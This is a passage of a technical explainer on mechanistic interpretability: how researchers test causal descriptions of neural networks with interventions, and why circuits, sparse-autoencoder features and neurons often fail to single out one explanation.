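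An output of 12 doesn't establish that h holds x + y, because the output would also be 12 if h held x + z or y + z. Each number in the second run is 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so the sum of any two goes up by 6. Taking h from a run on (10, 20, 40) instead would distinguish these possibilities.

| What h holds | Output with h from (4, 5, 6) | Output with h from (10, 20, 40) |
|---|---|---|
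| x + y | 12 | 33 |
| x + z | 12 | 52 |
| y + z | 12 | 61 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 70 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore need many swaps. Geiger and colleagues could try all of them on a toy network they built by hand. Its input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. It has to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The description has two intermediate variables, one for each pair, which record whether the shapes in that pair match. There are 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 ways to replace a given variable's value with its value from another run, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to replace both variables' values with values from separate runs. The network and the description gave the same answer every time.

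For larger networks, researchers try a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the network and the description give the same output ÷ swaps tried

If both runs in every swap used the same input, this score would be ordinary accuracy. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab point out that a network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still score lower on swaps, because it gets the right answers by some other method. They also use swaps as training examples, so that a network learns to keep w in h.

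A score below 100% isn't always a reason to reject a description. Suppose a network for the shapes task mistakes one pair of different shapes for a match. A description that included this mistake would fit perfectly. But Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that a simpler description without the mistake may explain more, because it lets us say that the network misjudged the pair.

A score of 100% isn't conclusive either. The measure compares only outputs, so it can't detect an invented step that has no effect on the description's output. Méloux and colleagues also found that many algorithms can match the same small network (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

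### Searching for the right directions

In a trained network, a variable seldom has neurons to itself. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons that store x₁ and x₂ on axes tilted by 20 degrees:

n₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂

n₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Overwriting n₁ changes a mixture of x₁ and x₂. But rotating the neurons' values back by 20 degrees recovers the two variables, so a researcher can change one without changing the other and then rotate the result forward again.

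Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation when nobody knows the angle. The researcher chooses a description, a layer and the number of dimensions, k, that a variable should occupy. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both activations, copies k coordinates from the second to the first, rotates back and lets the network finish. It compares the output with the description's output after the same swap, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to make the predicted answer more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two runs, the altered activation is

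h = h₁ + P(h₂ − h₁)

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the chosen k dimensions. Everything outside them stays as it was in the first run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates, some of which hold activity that is irrelevant to the behaviour. Researchers originally had to find k by trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns it too.

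The search succeeded on a network that had learned a version of the shapes task from examples. No grouping of its neurons matched the description, but Geiger, Harding and Icard report that rotating a hidden layer was enough to reveal the two matching variables.

The paper that introduced the method, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), also reports a success that was weaker than it first seemed. In a second network, the search found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog". But the dimensions it found could be split further into parts that recorded the identities of the two words. Moving both words from one run to another also moves the relation between them, so the swaps would work even if the network hadn't yet computed that relation. The dimensions found for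 the variable recording whether two objects are equal did not split in this way.

### Changes that should make no difference

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a description by replacing activations with ones from other inputs that, if the description is right, should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. In the adding network, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 50) both give w = 3, so we should be able to take h from the second run, insert it into the first and still get 6. Values that are irrelevant under the description can come from any input.

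Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions will probably agree in most cases, but each accepts some descriptions that the other rejects. Suppose h holds x + y and another hidden value, g, holds z, but somebody claims that h and g each hold all three numbers and that the output is the average of the two totals. When the input is (1, 2, 3), causal scrubbing may replace h only with its value on an input with the same values for everything h supposedly holds. The only such input is (1, 2, 3) itself, so nothing changes and the false description passes. An interchange intervention can expose the error by replacing h with its value on (4, 5, 6). If the description were correct, the output would be the average of 15 and 6, which is 10.5, but the network gives 12.

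Causal scrubbing can be stricter than ordinary swaps when one component feeds several others. An ordinary swap overwrites that component for all of them. Scrubbing first gives every route from input to output its own copy of the components along it, so two later components can receive values from different inputs. Ordinary swaps can't create these combinations, and some descriptions may fail only on them. But the number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the description, so the full test can take a lot of computation. Scrubbing also compares average results over many inputs, so errors in opposite directions may cancel.

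Other tests check, one step at a time, whether the network produces the right values at one stage when given the right values at the previous stage. Because these tests examine intermediate values, they can catch an invented step that comparing outputs would miss. But if a network does the same calculation twice and averages the results, a description that mentions only one of the copies will often pass.

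The tests also differ in how they treat small errors. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, and a description does the same calculation with slightly less precise numbers. The description scores well on a step-by-step test because every step is almost right. But it fails a test that compares final outputs, because the motion is chaotic and the two simulations eventually diverge widely. The step-by-step test is more useful to someone who wants to know which rule the network follows, and the final-output test is more useful to someone who wants to forecast its output.

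### How much does an explanation shorten a proof?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) judges an explanation by whether it helps prove that a network is accurate. The paper studies small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. But suppose we know that an attention head attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The head operates at the last position, so for each possible last number, we could check that the head attends more to the larger of any two numbers. This takes at most 64³, or about 262,000, comparisons. We would then check separately that the head copies each number correctly.

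*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation lets the verifier finish quickly and still return a figure close to the true accuracy. This is similar to Franklin-Hall's trade-off between the information in an explanation and the stability it adds, but here the trade-off is between computation and guaranteed accuracy, and researchers can measure both.

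Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network makes shorter proofs possible. They also found that the tightness of the guarantee could measure how faithful an explanation is. Their main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. Suppose 100 of these errors each move a score up or down by 0.1. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 1. A proof that doesn't examine the errors individually must allow for a total of 10, in case they all point the same way. These allowances add up through the network until the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

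The transformers in this work had a single layer and no feed-forward blocks, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights into them. Gross and colleagues couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about copying. They suggest that future work might use estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees. That would make the method easier to apply to larger networks, but the result would no longer be a proof.

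### A wrong description that passes every test

A proof covers every input in a set, but its value depends on which set someone chooses. If the inputs are too alike, a false description can pass even an exhaustive test.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The network copies x₁ to a hidden unit and then to the output, and x₂ has no effect on the output. Suppose we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The proposed description is a chain of three variables,

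Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃

in which each variable copies the one before. This would be right if Y₁ stood for x₁. But suppose somebody matches Y₁ with x₂, Y₂ with the hidden unit and Y₃ with the output.

Without any intervention, the network and the description agree on both inputs. If we set the hidden unit to 1 on the input (0, 0), the network's output becomes 1, and setting Y₂ to 1 in the description likewise makes Y₃ equal to 1. The two also agree under the other settings of the hidden unit, so the description satisfies the equation for causal abstraction even though it names the wrong cause. The mistake appears only on an input outside the set, such as (1, 0), where the description gives 0 and the network gives 1.

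Adding the condition x₁ = x₂ keeps the description from making false predictions, but the description still attributes the output to x₂. By Woodward's definition, x₂ isn't a cause, because changing it alone never changes the output. The test didn't detect this because it never changed x₂ alone.

For this network, one more input settles the matter, but with language models it is harder to notice which properties always occur together. For example, Wang and colleagues needed new sentences to tell whether GPT-2 was avoiding the subject of the last clause or the repeated name.

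Testing a description on more inputs helps, but no finite number of inputs can rule out every alternative, because a network could fit the description on every input tried so far and depart from it on the next. Any conclusion about untested inputs therefore depends on an assumption about which networks are plausible.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

The choice of map causes a deeper problem. Distributed alignment search usually looks for a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave the choice open because they worry that allowing only linear maps would rule out real structure.

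Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers are allowed to use any reversible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. Finding such an abstraction therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof covers interventions that use values from actual runs, which are the ones researchers normally make.

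It rests on five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as pieces of text are. No two inputs can produce the same activations at any layer, so each layer preserves all the information about the input. For every layer and every possible output, some activation must lead to that output. The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm a place. The network must also solve the task.

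Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real models. They show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a model may have outputs that no activation can produce, but this seems rare in practice.

Under these assumptions, each activation comes from only one input, so a complicated enough map can identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variables itself and put them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map only has to return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm would give.

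A strange recipe for adding three numbers first computes w = x + 2y and then w − y + z, which always gives the right sum. If we run it on (1, 2, 3) but replace w with its value from (4, 5, 6), which is 14, the output should be 14 − 2 + 3 = 15. A suitable map could make our adding network produce 15 too, although nothing in the network computed x + 2y.

The theorem shows that such maps exist but not that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They began with a three-layer network that got over 99% of the answers right on a version of the shapes task that used lists of numbers in place of shapes. With a rotation as the map, the score for the two matching variables fell substantially in the third layer. The scores were close to perfect in every layer with a more powerful map, itself a ten-layer neural network, so whether the variables seemed easier to find early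 in the network depended on the map. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

The next experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task of naming the indirect object. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly. It matched the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which couldn't do the task even after training, less well than it had before they were trained.

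The results for the largest model depended on how complex the map was. The model began to master the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had a nearly perfect score from the start of training to the end. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on. A rotation's score roughly followed the model's own performance and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

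These experiments go beyond the theorem because they include models that can't do the task, which violates the fifth assumption. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm for the equality task whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists for this algorithm, but every type of map they tried scored about 50%. They suspect that their non-linear maps weren't powerful enough.

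Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is uninformative. The risk of missing variables may be small for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks do store sequences of symbols that way.

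### What else should a map have to do?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. Even with a contrived map, we can control the network in the description's terms and correctly predict the effects of every such intervention, so they think the network does implement the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they also think some true claims of this kind explain little.

We usually want an explanation to cover untried inputs, and perhaps the system's behaviour after further training. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and can tell whether both pairs match or neither does. If she judges each pair and then compares the judgements, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. A map contrived to fit only shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this.

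Sutter and colleagues have evidence that supports this reply. They describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names, it scored low on sentences with different names, but their trained maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. So the test sentences need to be new and also differ from the training sentences in some way that shouldn't matter under the algorithm.

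Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two numbers might be asked about Turkish lira instead. The model tended to succeed on such variations when it had matched the new input to the algorithm it already used.

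But if almost any algorithm can pass, causal abstraction alone doesn't identify the algorithm that explains the network's behaviour, and researchers need a separate test of generalisation. The reply also leaves open which maps to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the variable is stored linearly, and otherwise some compromise between a map's accuracy and its complexity. Researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and never resolved it.

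Franklin-Hall's rule that a short label doesn't make an explanation simpler is another reason to distrust the eight-layer map. The label here is "the names are in the order ABBA", and only the map, a neural network that nobody understands, connects it to the model's activations. The description seems short because it leaves out the map, which contains most of the complexity.

This doesn't tell us how much complexity to accept, but it is a good reason to fit the same type of map to an untrained copy of the network as a control. If that map scores just as high, the original score is not evidence of what the trained network learned. The eight-layer map for Pythia fails this check, and the rotation does much better. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that a linear map may also learn the task on its own.

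## Does the evidence single out one way of dividing a network?

Suppose every customer at a café buys one coffee and one muffin, and the total is always £7. We could collect receipts for years without learning either price, because £4 for the coffee and £3 for the muffin fits them as well as £5 and £2. In statistics, the two prices are said not to be identifiable from these receipts, though one receipt for just a coffee would settle both. A statistical model is identifiable if, given its assumptions, enough data would single out one value for each of its unknown quantities.

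Méloux and colleagues applied this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call an explanation of a network identifiable if it is the only one that passes a fixed set of tests. The non-linear representation dilemma shows that tests can't single out one explanation if researchers may use any map they like. Méloux and colleagues asked whether stricter tests do better, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

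### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, meaning it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first tried a "where-then-what" strategy, which finds a circuit and then interprets it. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 of them got every answer right. Then they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

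The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts with an algorithm and searches the network for it. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks for "the first but not the second" and for "the second but not the first", and outputs 1 if it finds either. They used interchange interventions to test every way of matching these steps to groups of neurons. Both algorithms got perfect scores, with 159 successful matches in total.

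These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. The paper lists every matching formula for another XOR network, and two of them use the same pair of neurons. In one formula, the neurons represent "at least one input is 1" and "not both", while in the other they represent "neither" and "both". The formulas differ only in which activations count as 1. In the same network, two of the interpretations listed for one circuit differ only in the final gate. Those two gates give different outputs only when both of the values they receive are 0, which never happens on ordinary inputs. A researcher could tell them apart by forcing both values to 0. But the two algorithms in the main example do differ in substance, because their intermediate steps compute different things.

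When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

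The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### Many circuits in language models

Researchers can search a language model for circuits that differ from each other as much as possible, though nobody can list every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using the task of naming the indirect object. They looked for sets of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

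The two sets they report have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of about 32,500. Both produce the right name every time, yet they share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either set. Twenty searches without the penalty, each from a different random starting point, produced sets that all did the task well but had just 20 connections in common.

The amount of overlap depends heavily on the test. The easier test requires only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, and the least similar pair of circuits under it shared 6.4% of their connections. The least similar pair shared 34% when Chen and colleagues used a different search method and required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. They also ran ACDC repeatedly, changing only the order in which it considered the attention heads. About 29% of the connections appeared in every circuit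 when the removed connections carried values from another input, but only 4% did when they carried zeros. Zeroing most of a network puts it in a state it never enters in normal use, and a search that chooses among thousands of connections may assemble a solution that the intact model doesn't rely on.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found similar variety but reached a different conclusion. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, in which a model that has seen a sequence such as "A B C D" sees "A B C" again and has to produce "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but each worked on the other's tokens. In every model except the smallest, the connections found under most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.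 The tests can detect differences, since they found one in small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues counted a connection as common only if it appeared in all twenty of their sets, whereas Makou and colleagues required it to appear in only most of their conditions. The tasks and models also differ. Either way, two circuits with different connections may still work the same way, and a researcher who has found one circuit can't assume it is the only one.

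### Dictionaries that disagree

Sparse autoencoders don't single out one way of dividing a network either. They learn their units from the network's activations, but a researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and different sizes give different units. In a 2023 study by Bricken and others, a small dictionary had one unit for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

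In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries eventually reach a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, leaves nothing out and contains only units that can't be divided further. They compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 entries.

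First they added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information, but others improved it. For example, the 1,536-entry dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-entry dictionary had nothing like it. The larger dictionary had 657 entries with no close counterpart in the smaller one, so the smaller dictionary was missing information as well as being coarser.

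Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary, to see whether those directions were combinations of something simpler. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct original direction from five options 73% of the time. However, the decomposition accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

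Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 entries and used the same data in the same order, so only the random starting values differed. The researchers checked whether each entry from one run had a counterpart in the other 95, meaning an entry whose direction was within about 46 degrees. This threshold is lenient, but unrelated directions in such a large space are almost never that close.

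About 52% of the entries had a counterpart in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% had one in 5% or fewer. These unstable entries were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them barely changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions. Longer training reduced their share only to about 8%.

The unstable entries differed from run to run, but they spanned similar subspaces. A subspace is the set of points reachable by combining some directions, such as a plane within a room. We can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east of a landmark, or by its distance northeast and southeast. These descriptions use different axes for the same plane, and different training runs may likewise produce different axes for much the same subspace.

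Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were spread throughout the space, and the autoencoders found nearly all of them every time. The other 20 lay in a single plane, and the entries for them matched an entry in another run only about a quarter of the time.

The result for GPT-2 is less precise than this example. The subspace of the unstable entries has an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, so knowing it doesn't narrow things down much. The researchers also say they haven't shown that every unstable entry arises this way.

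### Is there a true decomposition to find?

One response is that the network has real parts that current methods aren't yet good enough to find. Williams and colleagues attribute the aim of finding such parts to Sharkey and others, who write of "carving neural networks at their joints". Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that if there is a true mechanism and two autoencoders find different concepts, the autoencoders can't both be right.

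They proved that two runs will find nearly the same dictionary if several conditions hold. The most important are that reconstruction errors are small, entries that occur together are distinct enough, and entries appear in varied combinations. They then brought the autoencoder closer to meeting those conditions by allowing negative strengths, penalizing overlapping entries, and having the encoder refine its answer in several steps.

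On artificial data made from a known dictionary, two runs with the full set of changes shared 99.7% of the entries that either run used for an activation, compared with 11% for a standard Top-k autoencoder. On Pythia-160M, the full set of changes gave 38%, slightly worse than the standard autoencoder's 40%. Allowing negative strengths without the other changes gave 63%.

Those results suggest that better methods can find a true dictionary if there is one, but they don't show whether a language model has one. Agreement between runs wouldn't show that either, because a method can make the same mistake every time. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, autoencoders with the older penalty on total strength had almost no unstable entries but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

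The argument that two dictionaries can't both be right holds only if someone makes a further claim, for example that the network computes with one set of axes and not the other. Without such a claim, both can be correct, just as "three miles north and four miles east" and the equivalent distances northeast and southeast describe the same location.

Williams and colleagues reject the search for what they call the One True Decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the only correct level. A part at one level, such as a neuron that fires, has its own mechanism at the next level down. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models suited to different aims. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this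 view, feature splitting may not be a defect. One entry is enough for detecting base64 text, but studying how a model handles digits within that text requires the finer entries.

A pluralist can still reject some decompositions. The researcher chooses the aim, but whether a decomposition serves it depends on the network. If changing the supposed parts doesn't have the predicted effects, the decomposition is wrong for anyone who wants to intervene. A control can also expose a bad decomposition. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automated descriptions of the entries could still score well, but few of the entries recurred between runs. Someone who relied on the descriptions alone could have mistaken the entries for meaningful parts of the model.

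These tests don't rule out silly parts, so the carving problem remains. Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons also support true predictions and successful interventions. A pluralist can say that quarter-neurons are inconvenient for every aim anyone has. That seems right, but then the pluralist is excluding them because they are inconvenient.

A researcher's purpose is less help in choosing between two explanations when they predict different things. Suppose two circuits both account for sentences of the form "Mary and John… John gave a drink to", but only one predicts that the model will also succeed when the names come in the other order. A researcher interested only in the first kind of sentence can use either circuit. Anyone interested in both orders has to test which prediction is true, because the purpose only determines which inputs the explanation has to cover.

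This situation is common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on 136 pairs of versions of the same task, across four tasks and three models. In more than half of the pairs, the circuits failed to transfer fully from one version to the other. Safety in situations nobody has anticipated involves inputs on which nobody can yet compare the explanations.

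Researchers could stop asking which parts are real. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how a constructive empiricist would treat a sparse autoencoder. Constructive empiricism is the view that a scientific theory should get the observable facts right but needn't be a true account of what lies behind them. On this view, a researcher could use an autoencoder's features to predict and control a model without claiming that they are the model's own concepts. The features would still have to give correct predictions on new inputs, so this approach doesn't settle a dispute over what those predictions should be.

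Hu and colleagues suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same across training runs and other conditions. For the unstable part of an autoencoder's dictionary, researchers might then describe a subspace without naming its individual directions. This description would be less specific but more likely to hold in other runs.

### Can brevity break a tie?

Méloux and colleagues found that when several explanations passed the same tests in their experiments, preferring the simplest didn't narrow them down to one. They also doubt that one extra node is a good enough reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

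It isn't always clear which explanation is shorter. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with an entry for each colour and each shape has six entries, and describing a blue square takes two of them. A dictionary with an entry for every combination has nine entries, but describing a blue square takes only one. An autoencoder's sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary because it uses fewer entries per description, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

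A shorter explanation can also be less accurate. Chen and colleagues cut the indirect object circuit down to three connections, running from the input through the first feed-forward block and one attention head to the output. This smaller circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time, while their larger sets of connections did so nearly every time. No single connection was essential, since the full model still scored at least 99.8% without any one of the three, but its score fell to about 31% when any two were removed.

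Under some conditions, the shortest description is the right one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one can identify a minimal set of features if, among other things, each data point combines only a few features and their directions overlap little. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an autoencoder has a unique best solution, which recovers the true features, when those features are extremely sparse and their directions don't interfere in certain ways. Both theorems assume that the data consist of sparse features, which is part of what we want to find out about a language model.

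Sometimes several explanations tie for shortest. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* that leads first to Simba and then to Scar. He chose 12 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B and set them to their activations on the simpler question of who the main character is. The model then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all.

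Changing four neurons was enough to change the answer, and more than one set of four worked. The four sets whose written answers Yavuz checked all included the same two neurons, so one could cautiously attribute the change to those two together with some others. But for some questions, no neuron was common to every set that worked, because changing either of two sets with no neurons in common was enough to make the model prefer the intermediate answer. Among questions on which changing all 12 neurons worked, this happened in 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

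Franklin-Hall's ratio doesn't distinguish between two sets that are equally brief and secure the outcome equally well. A researcher can look for an input, such as the receipt for a single coffee, or an intervention for which the two explanations give different predictions. If both sets contribute, the explanations weren't rivals, and a complete account has to be longer to include both.

Two descriptions of a network may also be impossible to tell apart by any test. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same experimental results. Physicists use whichever makes the problem easier. Interpretability researchers could do the same if they had good reason to think the two descriptions agree on every input and intervention, including the ones nobody has tried.

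## Are neurons, learned features or weights the better units?

Neuron-based and feature-based descriptions of a network lead to different predictions, if only because a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs the activations exactly, so researchers can test one against the other. For several years few did, because neurons seemed hopeless as units of description.

Nick Cammarata, who worked on some of the early studies, recounts the history in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The most famous tangled neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic rated neurons from a one-layer model on a scale of 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most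 generous measure. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron isn't a natural unit for people to understand and turned to sparse autoencoders, which it scaled up in 2024 to Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model.

Neurons regained support as units in January 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of feed-forward blocks are as sparse a set of units as the features learned by sparse autoencoders. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. The paper also identified a neuron circuit for questions like the one about Dallas, which require finding a city's state and then that state's capital.

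### A second look at the tangled neurons

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the examples that led them away from neurons, including one of Cammarata's own. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, believing that the network had run short of neurons and stored the car feature across the dog neurons for a later layer to recover. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination, so the dog neurons weren't storing the car feature for later use. As far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

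The other main example was the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neuron made sense. Cammarata blames architectural flaws that made the late layers overflow, and weak tools that made them look even worse. After ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Since the model was no bigger, a shortage of room alone can't have made the layer illegible.

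Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had several for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated things to share one, the smallest versions should have had the most neurons that responded to unrelated things. This result is the best evidence in the essay, but it comes from image classifiers, and a language model has far more miscellaneous facts to store.

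Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative.) Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Most cases where a neuron seems to mix unrelated jobs come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

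That history explains why the three things share a neuron, but it doesn't shorten the description much. To predict when the neuron will be active, someone still has to list the offshoots, because nobody would guess "do it yourself" from "iy". The list is a little like the pigeon's list of red targets, food and tickling, except that each item grew out of another.

Cammarata concedes that the 90% depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. A tool that looked only at the preceding text flagged some seemingly unrelated functions for the same neuron, but the neuron was often just detecting that the next word would be "boat".

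### Testing the neurons of one large model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports the measurements and sets out three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be bad units. A neuron might matter only as part of a cluster. It might be strongly active on inputs too varied for a short description to cover. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when, and how strongly, it fires.

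Their model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feed-forward layers contains many separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. A neuron in such a block multiplies two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

Here x is the block's input from the residual stream, g and u are the neuron's learned vectors, and SiLU is a smooth approximation of ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the two cases need separate descriptions.

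Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. An explanation can therefore leave out most weak activations with only a modest increase in loss. A different set of neurons is strongly active on each token, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. It also doesn't show that people can make sense of the strong activations.

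It is also hard to know whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studied a much smaller model, in which a 4.8% rise returned the loss to its level after only 27% of training. Models improve slowly late in training, so a small change in loss can reflect a lot of learning. An average can also hide bad errors on a few rare tokens.

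Next, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into modes. Each mode is one way the neuron takes part in the computation, and the texts involved need not share a topic. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for the vast majority of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

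AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is fairly easy, because knowing the topic is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. Telling it from a passage about Utah would test whether the description was exact.

The figure would also be less impressive in ordinary use if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for passages where it fires and for passages where it doesn't. The judge would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so the neuron would fire in fewer than one in six of the flagged passages.

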